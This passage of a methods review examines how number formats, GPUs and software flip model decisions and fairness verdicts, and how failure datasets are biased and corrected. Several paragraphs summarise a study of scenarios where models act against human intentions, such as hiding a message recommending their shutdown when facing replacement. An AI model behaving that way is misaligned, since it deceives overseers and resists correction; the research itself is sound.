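Accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, although 320 answers changed. The failure set lost 102 photographs and gained 114. Another 104 stayed in the set but received a different wrong answer, which matters to anyone who sorts failures by type.

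If n scores flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about √n cases. For the 216 photographs whose score flipped, that is about 15, and the actual net change was 12. On the 30 problems of an AIME exam, six flips would typically change accuracy by √6/30, or about 8 percentage points, which is why accuracy on small benchmarks can vary so much between machines. A net change much larger than √n suggests that the new setup tends to change scores in one direction.

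Flips also determine how much the failure sets from two setups overlap. If f is the average failure rate and d is the share of cases whose score flips, the Jaccard index of the two failure sets is

J = (2f − d) / (2f + d)

When d is 4%, the index is 0.92 for a model that fails half of the cases but 0.43 for one that fails 5% of them. The same number of flips therefore changes a much larger share of an accurate model's failure set.

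### Decisions near a threshold

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured flips in fairness audits, which check whether a model's decisions differ between groups such as men and women. They described 204,204 records to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and asked it to choose between two words, such as "HIGH" and "LOW" for income. The records came from public data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The model's score was the logit of one word minus the logit of the other, and a fixed threshold turned the score into a decision. Each record has a known outcome and two possible decisions, so every flip moves a record into or out of the failure set.

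Zhang and Chu divided the setup changes into two tiers. Tier 1 leaves the stored weights identical and changes only how the processor calculates products and sums. Tier 2 covers the low-precision setups that companies commonly use, which can also round the weights or replace parts of the software. The reference was FP64, a format with more than twice as many digits as FP32.

| Number format | Tier | Processor | Flips | Share of decisions |
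|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 1 | Nvidia H100, Nvidia RTX 4090, AMD MI350X | 0 on each | 0% |
| TF32 | 1 | H100 | 41 | 0.02% |
| TF32 | 1 | RTX 4090 | 39 | 0.02% |
| FP16 | 2 | RTX 4090 | 80 | 0.04% |
| BF16 | 2 | RTX 4090 | 546 | 0.27% |
| BF16 | 2 | H100 | 586 | 0.29% |
| BF16 | 2 | MI350X | 554 | 0.27% |
| FP8 | 2 | H100 | 3,654 | 1.79% |

The FP16 row and the BF16 row for the RTX 4090 come from an exploratory test that Zhang and Chu added after seeing the other results. FP16 has rounding errors about one-eighth the size of BF16's and caused about one-seventh as many flips. TF32 has as many digits as FP16 but caused half as many flips on the same GPU, probably because it rounds only the numbers that go into matrix multiplications.

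To see why some records flip and others don't, let s be a record's score in the reference run, t the threshold, and δ the error that the new setup adds. The decision changes when

s ≥ t > s + δ  or  s < t ≤ s + δ

A flip is therefore possible only if |s − t| ≤ |δ|. This is the same condition as for near-tied tokens, with the threshold in place of the tie. All TF32 flips occurred within 0.08 logits of the threshold, and the odds of a flip fell by a factor of about 50 for each tenfold increase in distance. FP8 errors are larger and flipped some records as far as 8.4 logits from the threshold.

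The number of flips also depends on how many records lie near the threshold. At the planned threshold, the model classified fewer than 0.1% of people as employed, although 45% were. Few scores were close to that threshold, and TF32 flipped two of the 75,763 employment decisions on the H100. When Zhang and Chu moved the threshold so that the model classified about 46% as employed, TF32 flipped 122 decisions and FP8 flipped 10,214, or 13%. Even strict FP32 flipped two at the new threshold, because their scores were equal to it. A flip rate measured at one threshold therefore doesn't apply to another, even for the same model, data and machine.

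### Do two machines flip the same cases?

TF32 flipped 58 records on the H100, the RTX 4090 or both. It flipped 22 of these on both GPUs, so the Jaccard index of the two sets of flips is 22/58, or 0.38. If each GPU had flipped random records at similar distances from the threshold, the index would have been about 0.21. Most of the excess overlap came from the mortgage data, and the overlap on the other three datasets was roughly what chance would produce.

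The 0.38 measures the overlap between the two GPUs' sets of flips. Their failure sets overlap much more, because only 36 of the 204,204 decisions differed between the GPUs. If the model failed on 10% of the records, the Jaccard index of the two failure sets would be above 0.99.

The H100 and the MI350X disagreed more in BF16. Their flips had an index of 0.31, which means the two GPUs gave different decisions on about 600 records, or 0.3%. This is still far less than in Cooper and colleagues' work, where the text differed on 31 to 100% of problems, probably because the model here makes only one decision per record.

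Flips are easier to predict in a small network. Zhang and Chu also tested a network with two hidden layers, in which TF32 flipped the same five records on both Nvidia GPUs. They then trained new versions of the network and predicted the flips by simulating the rounding. The predictions were exactly right for both GPUs at the planned thresholds, but one prediction failed on a third GPU, an RTX A6000.

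The language model has 36 layers, and tiny differences in early layers change how numbers round in later ones. Zhang and Chu simulated FP16 twice on the 16,267 records nearest the threshold, once with its normal range and once with the wider range of FP32. The direct effect of the range was negligible. The two simulations flipped 115 and 113 records, but only 54 records flipped in both, so a trivial change in the arithmetic hardly altered the number of flips but replaced about half of the records that flipped.

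Rounding errors can push results mostly in one direction. By default, a library for Apple's M5 chip cuts off extra digits in matrix multiplications instead of rounding to the nearest value. This flipped 31 of the small network's employment decisions, all in the same direction. Men accounted for 27 of those decisions, but only 54% of the records just below the threshold. This is one small result, but it shows that numerical errors can favour one group of cases.

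### Why FP8 flips are not just rounding

FP8 uses only 8 bits per number, half as many as BF16, and it is tempting to attribute all its flips to the coarser rounding. But switching to FP8 usually changes several other things too. Zhang and Chu examined this with Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters. Going from strict FP32 to FP8 flipped 2,156 of 20,000 employment decisions. They had also run two setups in between, which split the change into three steps:

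1. They switched from strict FP32 to BF16 in the same software, which flipped 380 decisions. This step also moved the model from two GPUs to one and replaced the attention kernel.
2. They ran the BF16 model in a different program, vLLM, which flipped 357.
3. They switched from BF16 to FP8 within vLLM, which flipped 1,967.

These add up to more than 2,156 because some decisions flipped back. The third step accounts for most of the change and is the best-controlled comparison, because the program and the GPU stay the same. But FP8 rounds the weights as well as the calculations, which makes the model slightly different, and vLLM uses different kernels for it. Zhang and Chu did not run strict FP32 in vLLM or FP8 in the first program, so they can't tell whether the effect of FP8 depends on the software.

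The software alone can matter as much as the GPU's manufacturer. When Qwen3-4B ran in BF16 in two different programs on the same H100, the two sets of flips had a Jaccard index of 0.19, compared with 0.31 between the H100 and AMD's MI350X in one program.

FP8's flips on the employment data also went mostly in one direction, with 2,044 of the 2,156 going from "not employed" to "employed" and 112 going the other way. The net change was 1,932, whereas random directions would typically give about 46. FP8 raised 84% of the scores, and the average change across all scores was +0.41 logits. This was similar in effect to lowering the threshold, and the share of people classified as employed rose from 45% to 54%.

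### Converting a model for other software

Rane's study supports the result for strict FP32. It covered four image classifiers and a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Four converters, ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, produced 34 strict FP32 versions of these models, all of which made the same decisions as the originals. No decision flipped on 7,854 photographs, so the true flip rate for each version is probably below 0.04%.

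TensorRT, like Triton, allows TF32 by default, and this flipped up to nine of a classifier's decisions. Its FP16 versions flipped up to 26.

INT8 caused many more flips, but part of the change came from the random choice of images used for calibration, the step in which the converter works out the range of values that the integers must cover. Rane built the INT8 version of ResNet-50 twice with the same converter and settings, but with a different random set of 256 calibration images each time. The two versions disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs, almost as often as the INT8 version in the table disagreed with the original. So ResNet-50 in INT8 can have different failure sets even on one machine, depending on the calibration images.

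When a conversion changed accuracy by no more than a point, most flips were again near-ties. For example, the original ResNet-50 gave one photograph a 14% probability of being a golden retriever and a 12% probability of being a cocker spaniel. After conversion with LiteRT, the probabilities were 12% and 16%. On another classifier, 84% of LiteRT's flips were among the 10% of photographs with the narrowest margins. The original model's margins predicted flips less reliably when a conversion damaged the model. In the worst case, 98% of decisions changed and accuracy fell by 84 points, which any test would reveal.

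Similar software tends to produce similar flips. ExecuTorch and LiteRT use closely related INT8 kernels, and they flipped the same ResNet-50 decisions 32 times as often as expected by chance. The Jaccard index between their sets of flips was about 0.64.

### When does the conclusion change?

Besides decisions, Zhang and Chu tracked verdicts for each model and dataset, including whether the gap between groups was below 5 percentage points, whether it was statistically significant, and how the models ranked. Tier 1 changed none of the 84 verdicts for Qwen3-4B or the 144 for the smaller models. It changed one verdict when they weighted the census records to match California's population, because the gap rose from 4.999 points in the reference run to 5.01 and 5.03 with TF32.

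Tier 2 changed 25 of the same 228 verdicts. Six of these were pass-or-fail verdicts at the 5-point limit, and all six were among the 17 for which the reference gap's 95% confidence interval already included the limit. None of the other 43 pass-or-fail verdicts changed. Zhang and Chu noticed this pattern only afterwards, and there was an exception: FP8 turned a clear failure into a pass on a test that compares error rates between men and women when the employment threshold was moved to match the real employment rate.

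The 24-billion-parameter model shows how a verdict can change without the model becoming fairer. In strict FP32, the share classified as employed differed by 5.7 points between men and women, and the model failed the audit. In FP8 the gap was 4.2 points, and it passed. But the model also classified many more people as employed in FP8. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the FP8 threshold so that the model classified as many people as employed as it had in FP32, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

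Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, compared ways of prompting and running a small model trained on the biology of ageing. They repeated part of the work on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU instead of an RTX 5090. The model's output differed in about 58% of calls, but its accuracies differed by at most one percentage point, and all nine conclusions they recalculated stayed the same.

This is good evidence that changing the GPU doesn't automatically invalidate a study. The result is also expected if flips cancel out, especially when the differences under study are large. The main conclusions compare two ways of running a model, so an error that affects both equally would also cancel out. But the comparison covers only one model and two GPUs with the same architecture, and Xu and Chen did not rerun their other analyses. Similar accuracies also don't show that the same questions failed,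 which is what matters for a failure set.

Coding tasks may be more sensitive to hardware than multiple-choice questions. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Between H100 and A100 GPUs, accuracy on three question-answering tests differed by at most 0.3 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, one version's score differed by five tasks (3.0 points) and the other's by six (3.7 points). These differences are calculated from the reported standard deviations. At least that many tasks must have changed between pass and fail, and more if some changes cancelled out. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, also differed by six tasks, so the effect isn't specific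 to diffusion models.

The "sample-level" standard deviation that Fang and colleagues use doesn't support their argument that individual cases vary far more than these scores suggest. It is between 0.43 and 0.50 for the GPU comparisons with LLaDA. But since each answer counts as 0 or 1, a model with accuracy p has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)) across questions, even if every answer is identical on both machines. At 73% accuracy, that is 0.44. In one of their tests, changing the temperature had no effect on a model's accuracy, and the measure was still 0.41.

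Precision can change a model's answer even when the answer stays wrong. One question describes a tall, intelligent boy who has a scar and is a good drummer, and asks which trait he most likely inherited. The reference answer is his height. LLaDA chose the scar in INT8 and his intelligence in BF16 and FP16. The question stays in the failure set at all three precisions, but a researcher trying to explain the error would see a different mistake in INT8 than in the other two.

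### Why a comparison needs a rerun on the same machine

Two runs on the same machine can also differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, their failure sets had a Jaccard index of only one third. A comparison between machines therefore needs a rerun on the same machine as its baseline.

For independent runs, the right baseline follows from the failure probabilities. Suppose a case fails with probability p on machine A and q on machine B. The chance that its score differs between the machines is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The chance that it differs between two runs on A is 2p(1 − p), and on B it is 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

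(p − q)²

Subtracting the rate at which scores change between reruns on one machine from the rate at which they change between machines gives zero if the machines are equivalent, and a small difference if they differ moderately. For example, a case that fails 40% of the time on one machine and 60% on the other changes its score in 52% of comparisons between machines and in 48% of reruns on either machine. Without the reruns, almost all of the 52% could be mistaken for an effect of the hardware.

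*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) applied such a baseline to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each seed, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures, scores its confidence in each, and ranks them. Pazienza tested 60 proteins, each with a bound molecule, using five seeds per protein, for a total of 300 predictions per machine. The weights, inputs and seeds stayed the same. A prediction succeeded if the top-ranked candidate placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position and passed a set of physical checks.

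The baseline was a second run on the same machine with the model recompiled, meaning translated again into instructions for that processor. About 30% of predictions failed, and the last column shows the overlap between failure sets estimated from this rate.

| Change | Top-ranked candidate differs | Success differs | Jaccard index of failure sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompiling on either of two Google TPUs | 0% | 0% | 1 |
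| Recompiling on an Nvidia L4 GPU | 7.3% | 1.7% | 0.95 |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% | 0.89 |
| New seed on TPU v6e | Not comparable | 9.7% | 0.72 |

Repeated runs on each TPU gave identical results, so all the differences between the two TPUs came from the change of TPU. Recompiling alone explains part of the difference between the TPU v6e and the L4, but the top-ranked candidate still changed 13.3 points more often between them than between two runs on the L4. Whether a case succeeded changed only 1.7 points more often, with an interval that includes zero.

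As a baseline, Pazienza recompiled the model on the A100, and the top-ranked candidate changed in 10.0% of predictions. It differed in 12.0% between the L4 and the A100, and the extra 2 points could be chance. Between the H100 and the A100, it differed in 20.7%, about twice the baseline. Comparisons with an ordinary CPU gave differences of 16 to 19%.

AlphaFold 3's changes came mostly from near-ties, as in the other studies. Between the two TPUs, the top-ranked candidate changed in 38% of the predictions with the narrowest confidence margins and 7% of those with the widest. The structures barely changed. Across nine comparisons, including some that changed only the settings, there were 39 cases in which the top-ranked candidate changed and the result switched between success and failure. In 33 of them, the molecule was within 2 ångströms both times, and the outcome depended on a check of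 its minimum distance from the protein.

These small shifts can still affect a benchmark. When Pazienza counted only the best-ranked structure from all five seeds, success rates differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between machines, or four of the 60 proteins.

Identical results across runs on one machine don't guarantee the same results on another. Forcing deterministic calculations removed all variation between runs on the L4, but 21.0% of its predictions still differed from the TPU v6e's. Running the main part of the model in FP32 alone left 20.0% of predictions different, and using the most precise matrix multiplication alone left 20.7%. Making both changes reduced the difference to 0.3% but increased running time by about 50%.

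The five studies differ in how well they separate the effect of a new setup from ordinary variation:

| Study | Rerun in the same setup | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chu | Nearly every setup | Same decisions |
| Rane | The original models | Identical outputs |
| Pazienza | All TPUs and GPUs, but not the CPU | Top-ranked candidate changed in 0% on TPUs and 7 to 10% on GPUs |
| Xu and Chen | A different model, on the same type of GPU | Same scores on all 799 questions |
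| Fang and colleagues | None reported | Unknown |

The GPUs in Fang and colleagues' tests differed by five or six programming tasks, but without a rerun, that difference could be ordinary variation between runs. One matching rerun isn't conclusive either. Zhang and Chu ran the 24-billion-parameter model twice in BF16 with vLLM and got the same decisions both times, but a third run changed four of them.

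## What do dataset builders disclose?

Dataset builders usually explain how they selected their cases but often say much less about the machine that ran the model. Even Zhang and Chu, whose study is about number formats and hardware, concede that "every record in this study is incomplete" by their own standard. They didn't record which version of the library supplied the GPU kernels or, for some runs, how the software grouped requests into batches.

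### Where the cases came from

Shah and colleagues describe most of the steps they took to build *AIFaultBench* from GitHub. They began with 5,365 AI projects that had at least 500 stars and recent activity, then dropped those with fewer than ten watchers or ten closed issues. From the remaining projects they sampled 1,000 issues. They gave each issue a point for each of four kinds of information it contained, such as steps to reproduce the failure, and subtracted a point for each kind it lacked. They kept only issues with a positive total, which required at least three of the four kinds.

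Shah and colleagues disclose that their rules "favor active Python repositories with established community interest". Their points system also favors detailed bug reports. Bugs with such reports should be easier to reproduce, so the 84.7% that the team reproduced is probably higher than the rate for ordinary reports. Readers can infer this because the rule is public. But the paper doesn't explain how the team divided the sample of 1,000 among the benchmark's six types of AI system, so readers can't calculate how likely an issue was to be included.

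Saban says that *FailureScope* screens for tasks on which "at least one frontier model fails", and gives the pool size and number of survivors for each source benchmark. In MBPP, 98.2% of the programming tasks survived, compared with 7.8% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Without these figures, nobody could have noticed the probable scoring fault. However, none of the eleven limitations Saban lists concerns the screen, and the main text doesn't give the temperature or the number of runs for the single-question tasks.

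Sometimes dataset builders change a test until failures appear. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's situation affects its willingness to act against human intentions, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. Their first versions of the tests typically produced no such behaviour, so they rewrote them, in some cases trying around a dozen changes.

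Järviniemi and colleagues explain how tuning a scenario can mislead. Suppose a model faces replacement in a scenario, and a researcher adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. If the researcher then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour, some of the drop would be regression to the mean, because the researcher tuned only the version with the threat. The team therefore tried each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. They also published the probability of each condition, such as 75% for a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it. Readers can use these probabilities to reweight the conditions, but they can't calculate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the scenarios were chosen because they produced it.

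### Do unequal counts indicate bias?

Yu and colleagues collected far more failures from Qwen users than from DeepSeek users. They write that the unequal counts "do not indicate bias in our methodology" but reflect how many reports each community files. Their figures allow a partial check of this explanation. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model family | GitHub stars | All issues | Confirmed failures | Share of issues kept |
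|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 223,200 | 1,475 | 86 | 5.8% |
| Llama | 103,300 | 1,578 | 170 | 10.8% |
| Qwen | 45,700 | 2,249 | 449 | 20.0% |

Qwen has 5.2 times as many confirmed failures as DeepSeek but only 1.5 times as many issues. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from the filtering, which kept a much larger share of Qwen's issues than of DeepSeek's. Popularity as measured by stars doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek has almost five times as many stars.

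The filtering may still have been fair, because DeepSeek's pages might attract more general questions and fewer reports of real failures. But the filter might have missed more failures in one family than in another. Its first step searched for English words such as "error" and "crash", so it would have dropped a report written entirely in Chinese. This could have affected both Qwen and DeepSeek, and we can't tell which lost more reports.

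Yu and colleagues are right that unequal counts alone don't show bias, but their explanation doesn't rule it out, because it concerns how many issues users file, not how many the filter keeps. They report the number of issues left after each step only for the three families combined. Separate counts for each family would show which steps removed DeepSeek's issues, and checking some of the discarded issues would show whether the filter had thrown out real failures.

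Qwen accounts for 64% of the failures, so figures for the whole dataset, such as the share of failures that are crashes (61.1%), mostly describe Qwen.

### Attempts that usually disappear

Collectors often retry a task until it works and publish only the successful attempt. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) also kept the failed attempts. They ran a robot-control model on kitchen and study tasks in a simulator. To create training examples of recovery, when the model failed, a person took over from near the start of the failure and tried to complete the task. The table shows the 2,799 attempts on the failures selected for this purpose. The full log has 24 more, on failures that the team later set aside.

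| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Success, accepted | 2,400 |
| Success, discarded by the operator | 71 |
| Operator gave up | 309 |
| Time ran out | 4 |
| Fault in the simulated physics | 15 |

Excluding physics faults, 88.8% of the recovery attempts in the log succeeded. A dataset with only the 2,400 accepted recoveries would suggest that a person can always rescue the task.

Li and colleagues describe their failures as "a screened, quota-based subset". They aimed to collect five failures for training and eight for testing from each combination of task and difficulty level, however often the model failed there, so the number of failures per task can't be used to tell which tasks are hardest for the model. They also disclose that they count an attempt as a failure if it doesn't finish within 1.5 times the average length of a demonstration. As with a token limit, some attempts counted as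 failures would have succeeded with more time. One person did all the annotation, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

### Runs that never finished

Some runs produce no result because a server stops responding or a program crashes. About 6% of the runs in *Propensity Inference* ended this way. Another 1% failed at first but succeeded when the software retried them.

Lost runs bias a failure rate only if they are related to the outcome. Let F be 1 for a run with the unwanted behaviour, and K be 1 for a run that finishes. The rate among finished runs is

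P(F = 1 | K = 1) = P(F = 1) × P(K = 1 | F = 1) / P(K = 1)

If runs with the behaviour finish as often as the rest, the fraction equals 1 and the rate is correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs would show the behaviour and 60 runs are lost. If the losses are random, we expect about 188 of the 940 finished runs to show it, which is still 20%. If all 60 lost runs would have shown it, only 140 of the 940 finished runs show it, or 14.9%.

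Whether a run is lost can depend on its outcome even when errors occur at random. If each request to the model has a 1% chance of crashing the run, and runs with the behaviour take 20 requests while the others take five, about 18% of runs with the behaviour will crash, compared with 5% of the others. A true rate of 20% will then appear as 17.7%. Järviniemi and colleagues name this as one pattern to worry about. Another is an action by the model that crashes the test environment.

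Järviniemi and colleagues therefore read through the error messages. More than 95% came from outside services, for example when the software tried to fetch an access key. The errors also came in short bursts during which every new run failed. They concluded that most of the lost runs had probably stopped before the model wrote anything, so those losses "could not be selectively filtering based on outcomes".

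This is a good argument, although it relies partly on inference about when the runs stopped. Errors from other sources affect at most about 0.3% of all runs, too few to matter for the overall 21% rate of unwanted behaviour. They could matter for rare behaviour, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in only 1 of 1,496 runs of one test, so even a few selectively lost runs would change that estimate severalfold.

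### Seeds, precision and hardware

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked language models how many words were in a list. They used greedy decoding, drew the lists with a fixed seed, and report that "every model sees the identical strings". They give the seeds in an appendix. They also explain that they left out one version of the OLMo model because it nearly always refused to give a number.

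Their list of models includes the precision of each one. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were better at counting lists of even length than of odd length, by 36 and 40 percentage points. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the gap was only 10 points. But that version ran in a 4-bit format and the smaller ones in BF16, so either size or precision could explain the change. A reader who knew only the model names would probably credit the size. The description of the setup doesn't name the GPUs, so a reader who gets different answers can't tell whether a different GPU is the cause.

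An "FP32" label can be wrong even without hidden TF32. According to Zhang and Chu, vLLM's automatic setting uses FP16 to run a model stored in FP32.

Saban fixed the seed for every random step in grouping the *FailureScope* tasks, but a second run still produced 23 groups instead of 25. Saban attributes the difference to the sensitivity of the grouping algorithm.

*AIFaultBench* preserves more of the execution setup than the other datasets here. Each bug comes with the version of the source code, a list of required packages, setup scripts, the commands that trigger the failure and, where available, the program's output. Shah and colleagues also state what counts as the same failure. A crash must give exactly the same error message, and a wrong numerical result must be within 5% of the reported one. But they warn that changes to "dependencies, services, or hardware can prevent users from observing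 a reported failure". They don't mention a separate entry for hardware when they describe the files, although the logs may contain this information. If a bug doesn't appear on a new machine, the user may have to search those logs to find out what has changed.

### What reporting standards ask for

The best-known standard for documenting datasets is Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. It is a list of questions for dataset builders, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. One question is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and how the builders drew it. An honest answer for a failure set would describe the failure screen. Another question is what equipment or software collected the data. Builders could describe the execution setup in their answer, but the question doesn't require them to give the number format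 or batch size.

Rules for auditing AI systems have a similar gap. Zhang and Chu looked at New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring software and at US guidance on two subjects, how banks manage the risks of their models and how medical devices that use AI can be changed. The medical guidance counts new hardware as a change, but none of the three mentions numerical precision. A company could therefore pass an audit with a model in one numerical format and deploy it in another without the audit report showing the difference.

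### The audit stability protocol

To close this gap, Zhang and Chu propose an audit stability protocol for fairness audits, with six steps:

1. **Declare.** Before scoring anything, the auditor lists the execution setups that the audit will cover, along with the groups, tests and thresholds. The list must include the setup used in service, strict FP32, and a reference, normally FP64.
2. **Check.** In each run, the software reads back its precision settings and multiplies two test matrices, to compare the result with FP64.
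3. **Score.** The auditor runs the same model on all the records in every setup, at least twice.
4. **Measure.** The auditor counts the flips in each setup and finds the lowest and highest value of every statistic.
5. **Classify.** A verdict is numerically robust if every run in every setup gives the same one. Otherwise it depends on the setup. The auditor reports separately whether sampling uncertainty leaves the verdict open.
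6. **Resolve.** If a verdict depends on the setup, the auditor judges the setup used in service or narrows the list, and says which.

The main result is the stability interval. If M is a statistic, such as the gap between two groups, and M(e, r) is its value in run r under setup e, the interval is

I(M) = [min M(e, r), max M(e, r)]

over all runs and all declared setups. For the 24-billion-parameter model, which failed the audit in strict FP32 but passed in FP8, the interval for the gap between men and women was 5.67 to 5.68 points over strict FP32 and TF32. Adding the BF16 and FP8 setups widened it to 4.17 to 5.68 points, which spans the 5-point limit, so the verdict depended on the setup.

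The auditor must choose the setups because a company that chose its own could pick one in which its model passes. The interval covers only the declared setups. It isn't a confidence interval, so it can be very narrow even when a small sample leaves the verdict uncertain.

The matrix test in step 2 catches some wrong labels. Its error was about 0.0000004 in strict FP32 and 0.0003 in TF32, so it would detect a run that used TF32 by mistake. But the test checks the setting rather than every calculation, so it could miss a kernel that doesn't follow the setting. When a company hosts the model and the auditor can't confirm the setup, Zhang and Chu recommend recording the setup as unverified.

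The protocol can be expensive. A million decisions with the 4-billion-parameter model cost about $42 on a rented H100 in strict FP32 and $6 in BF16. The larger model needed more than 22 times as much GPU time in strict FP32 as in BF16. Zhang and Chu suggest rescoring only the records near the threshold, but they haven't tested whether this misses flips.

Builders of failure sets could use the same approach by declaring a few setups, running the whole pool in each, and reporting the range of failure rates. They would also need to publish the results for each case, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the failure rate.

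### A filled-in record

The record below describes an invented failure set of 592 physics questions. For each field, the last column gives an analysis that would be impossible or require guesswork if the builder left that field out.

| Field | Entry | What its absence would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | 5,000 questions from public school exams | Calculating how often the model fails |
| Collection rule | Keep a question if at least three of its five runs fail | Calculating each question's inclusion probability |
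| Filter model and version | Heron-8B (invented), weights of 3 March 2026, with a checksum of the file | Telling whether a ranking penalises the filter model or its relatives |
| Number of runs | Five per question, with every result stored | Estimating how many of the failures would recur |
| Scorer | A program that accepts numbers within 1% of the reference answer and fails unreadable answers | Separating wrong physics from formatting problems and wrong labels |
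| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, limit of 4,096 tokens, seed stored for each run | Separating truncated answers from wrong ones, and judging whether users would meet the same failures |
| Precision | BF16 for weights and intermediate results | Testing whether a change of number format explains a flip |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 | Comparing another GPU with a rerun on the original type |
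| Software versions | vLLM 0.25.0, PyTorch 2.11.0, CUDA 12.9, and the full prompt template with a fixed date | Telling a software or prompt change from a hardware effect |
| Batch size | 32, with the questions in a stored order | Recreating the same batches to replay a particular answer |
| Discarded cases | 4,360 questions that did not meet the rule, and 48 that reviewers removed as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, all stored with their results; 75 runs lost to network errors and repeated | Comparing failures with passes, and checking whether the cleaning or the lost runs favoured certain questions |

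Researchers can fill some of these gaps later. If the exam questions are still public, they can rebuild the pool and run the model on it again, and anyone with the stored answers can apply a new scorer. But if nobody recorded the GPU, software or batch size, researchers can rarely infer them from the answers. A builder who uses a company's API should enter "unknown" in those fields and record the provider, the model name and the time of each request.

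## How can the biases be corrected?

Each bias has its own remedy, and nearly all the remedies need new data, such as new runs, checked labels or some of the cases that the model passed.

| Bias | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Some failures happened by chance | Run the selected cases again and report only the new results | At least one more run per case |
| The filter model and its relatives score too low | Report results for other models | The filter model drops out of the ranking |
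| Some reference answers are wrong | Have people check the labels | Expert time, and often a much smaller dataset |
| There are no passes to compare with | Add a random sample of the passes | More cases to store and annotate |

### Adding a sample of the passes

A case-control study compares cases that have some outcome with a random sample of those that don't. Suppose one run of a model produces 180 failures and 820 passes, and a feature such as a negation appears in 90 of the failures and 164 of the passes. Annotating all 1,000 cases would take too long, so the collector keeps every failure and a random one in four of the passes. These are the expected counts:

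| | Failures | All passes | Sampled passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 90 | 164 | 41 |
| Without the feature | 90 | 656 | 164 |

With the feature, the odds of failure are 90 to 164 in the full pool and 90 to 41 in the sample. Without it, the odds are 90 to 656 in the full pool and 90 to 164 in the sample. The odds ratio is 4 in both the pool and the sample, because sampling divides both pass counts by four.

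Sampling does change failure rates. Among cases with the feature, the rate is 35% (90/254) in the full pool but 69% (90/131) in the sample. Counting each sampled pass four times restores the original rate, since 90/(90 + 4 × 41) is 35%.

The smaller sample also makes the odds ratio less precise. Its 95% interval is 2.6 to 6.3 with the 385 sampled cases and 2.9 to 5.6 with all 1,000.

Logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, needs only one correction. If A is 1 for cases with the feature and 0 for the rest, the model is

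ln(odds of failure) = β₀ + β₁A

In the sample, β₁ is ln 4, which is already correct, and β₀ is ln(90/164), or −0.60. Because the collector kept one pass in four, we subtract ln 4 from the intercept β₀. This gives −1.99, or ln(90/656), the same as in the full pool. (It is a coincidence that the odds ratio in this example is also 4.)

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the general formula. If τ is the failure rate in the pool and ȳ is the share of failures in the sample, the corrected intercept is

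β₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is 0.18 and ȳ is 180/385, so the expression in square brackets equals 4. The formula helps when nobody recorded the sampling rate but the pool's failure rate is known. If we knew only that the pool's failure rate was between 10% and 25%, we could still calculate that the failure rate for cases with the feature was between 22% and 45%. The statistics package Zelig accepts such a range.

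The alternative is to weight the cases within the regression, a method that King and Zeng credit to Manski and Lerman (1977). Each failure gets the weight τ/ȳ and each pass gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), so a pass has four times the weight of a failure in this example. King and Zeng note that correcting the intercept is slightly more precise if the regression has the right form, but weighting works better if the form is wrong and the sample is large. The usual standard errors are badly wrong under weighting, so they have to be calculated differently.

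King and Zeng study wars, which are much rarer than most model failures. Of their 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were of pairs at war. They suggest starting with all the events and an equal number of non-events, then adding non-events until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. Collecting more than two to five times as many non-events as events is seldom worthwhile.

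The passes must come from the same source as the failures. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the whole population, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. King and Zeng suggest comparing the patients with people who took the same test and turned out not to have the disease. Comparing failures from user reports with passes from a benchmark would be a similar mistake.

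Sampled passes can also correct collider bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, negation and long calculations were unrelated in the pool but strongly related among the 360 failures. None of the 640 passes had either feature. Adding one in four of them to the failures gives an odds ratio between the two features of (40 × 160)/(160 × 160), or 0.25. Weighting those passes by four returns the odds ratio to 1. The weights are necessary because this odds ratio is between two features, not between a feature and failure.

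### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Counting each sampled pass four times is an example of inverse-probability weighting. The general method comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let yᵢ be some property of case i, πᵢ its inclusion probability, and N the number of cases in the pool. The estimated average over the pool is

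(1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum covers only the sampled cases. A case enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so on average it contributes exactly yᵢ. In the example, π is 1 for failures and 1/4 for passes.

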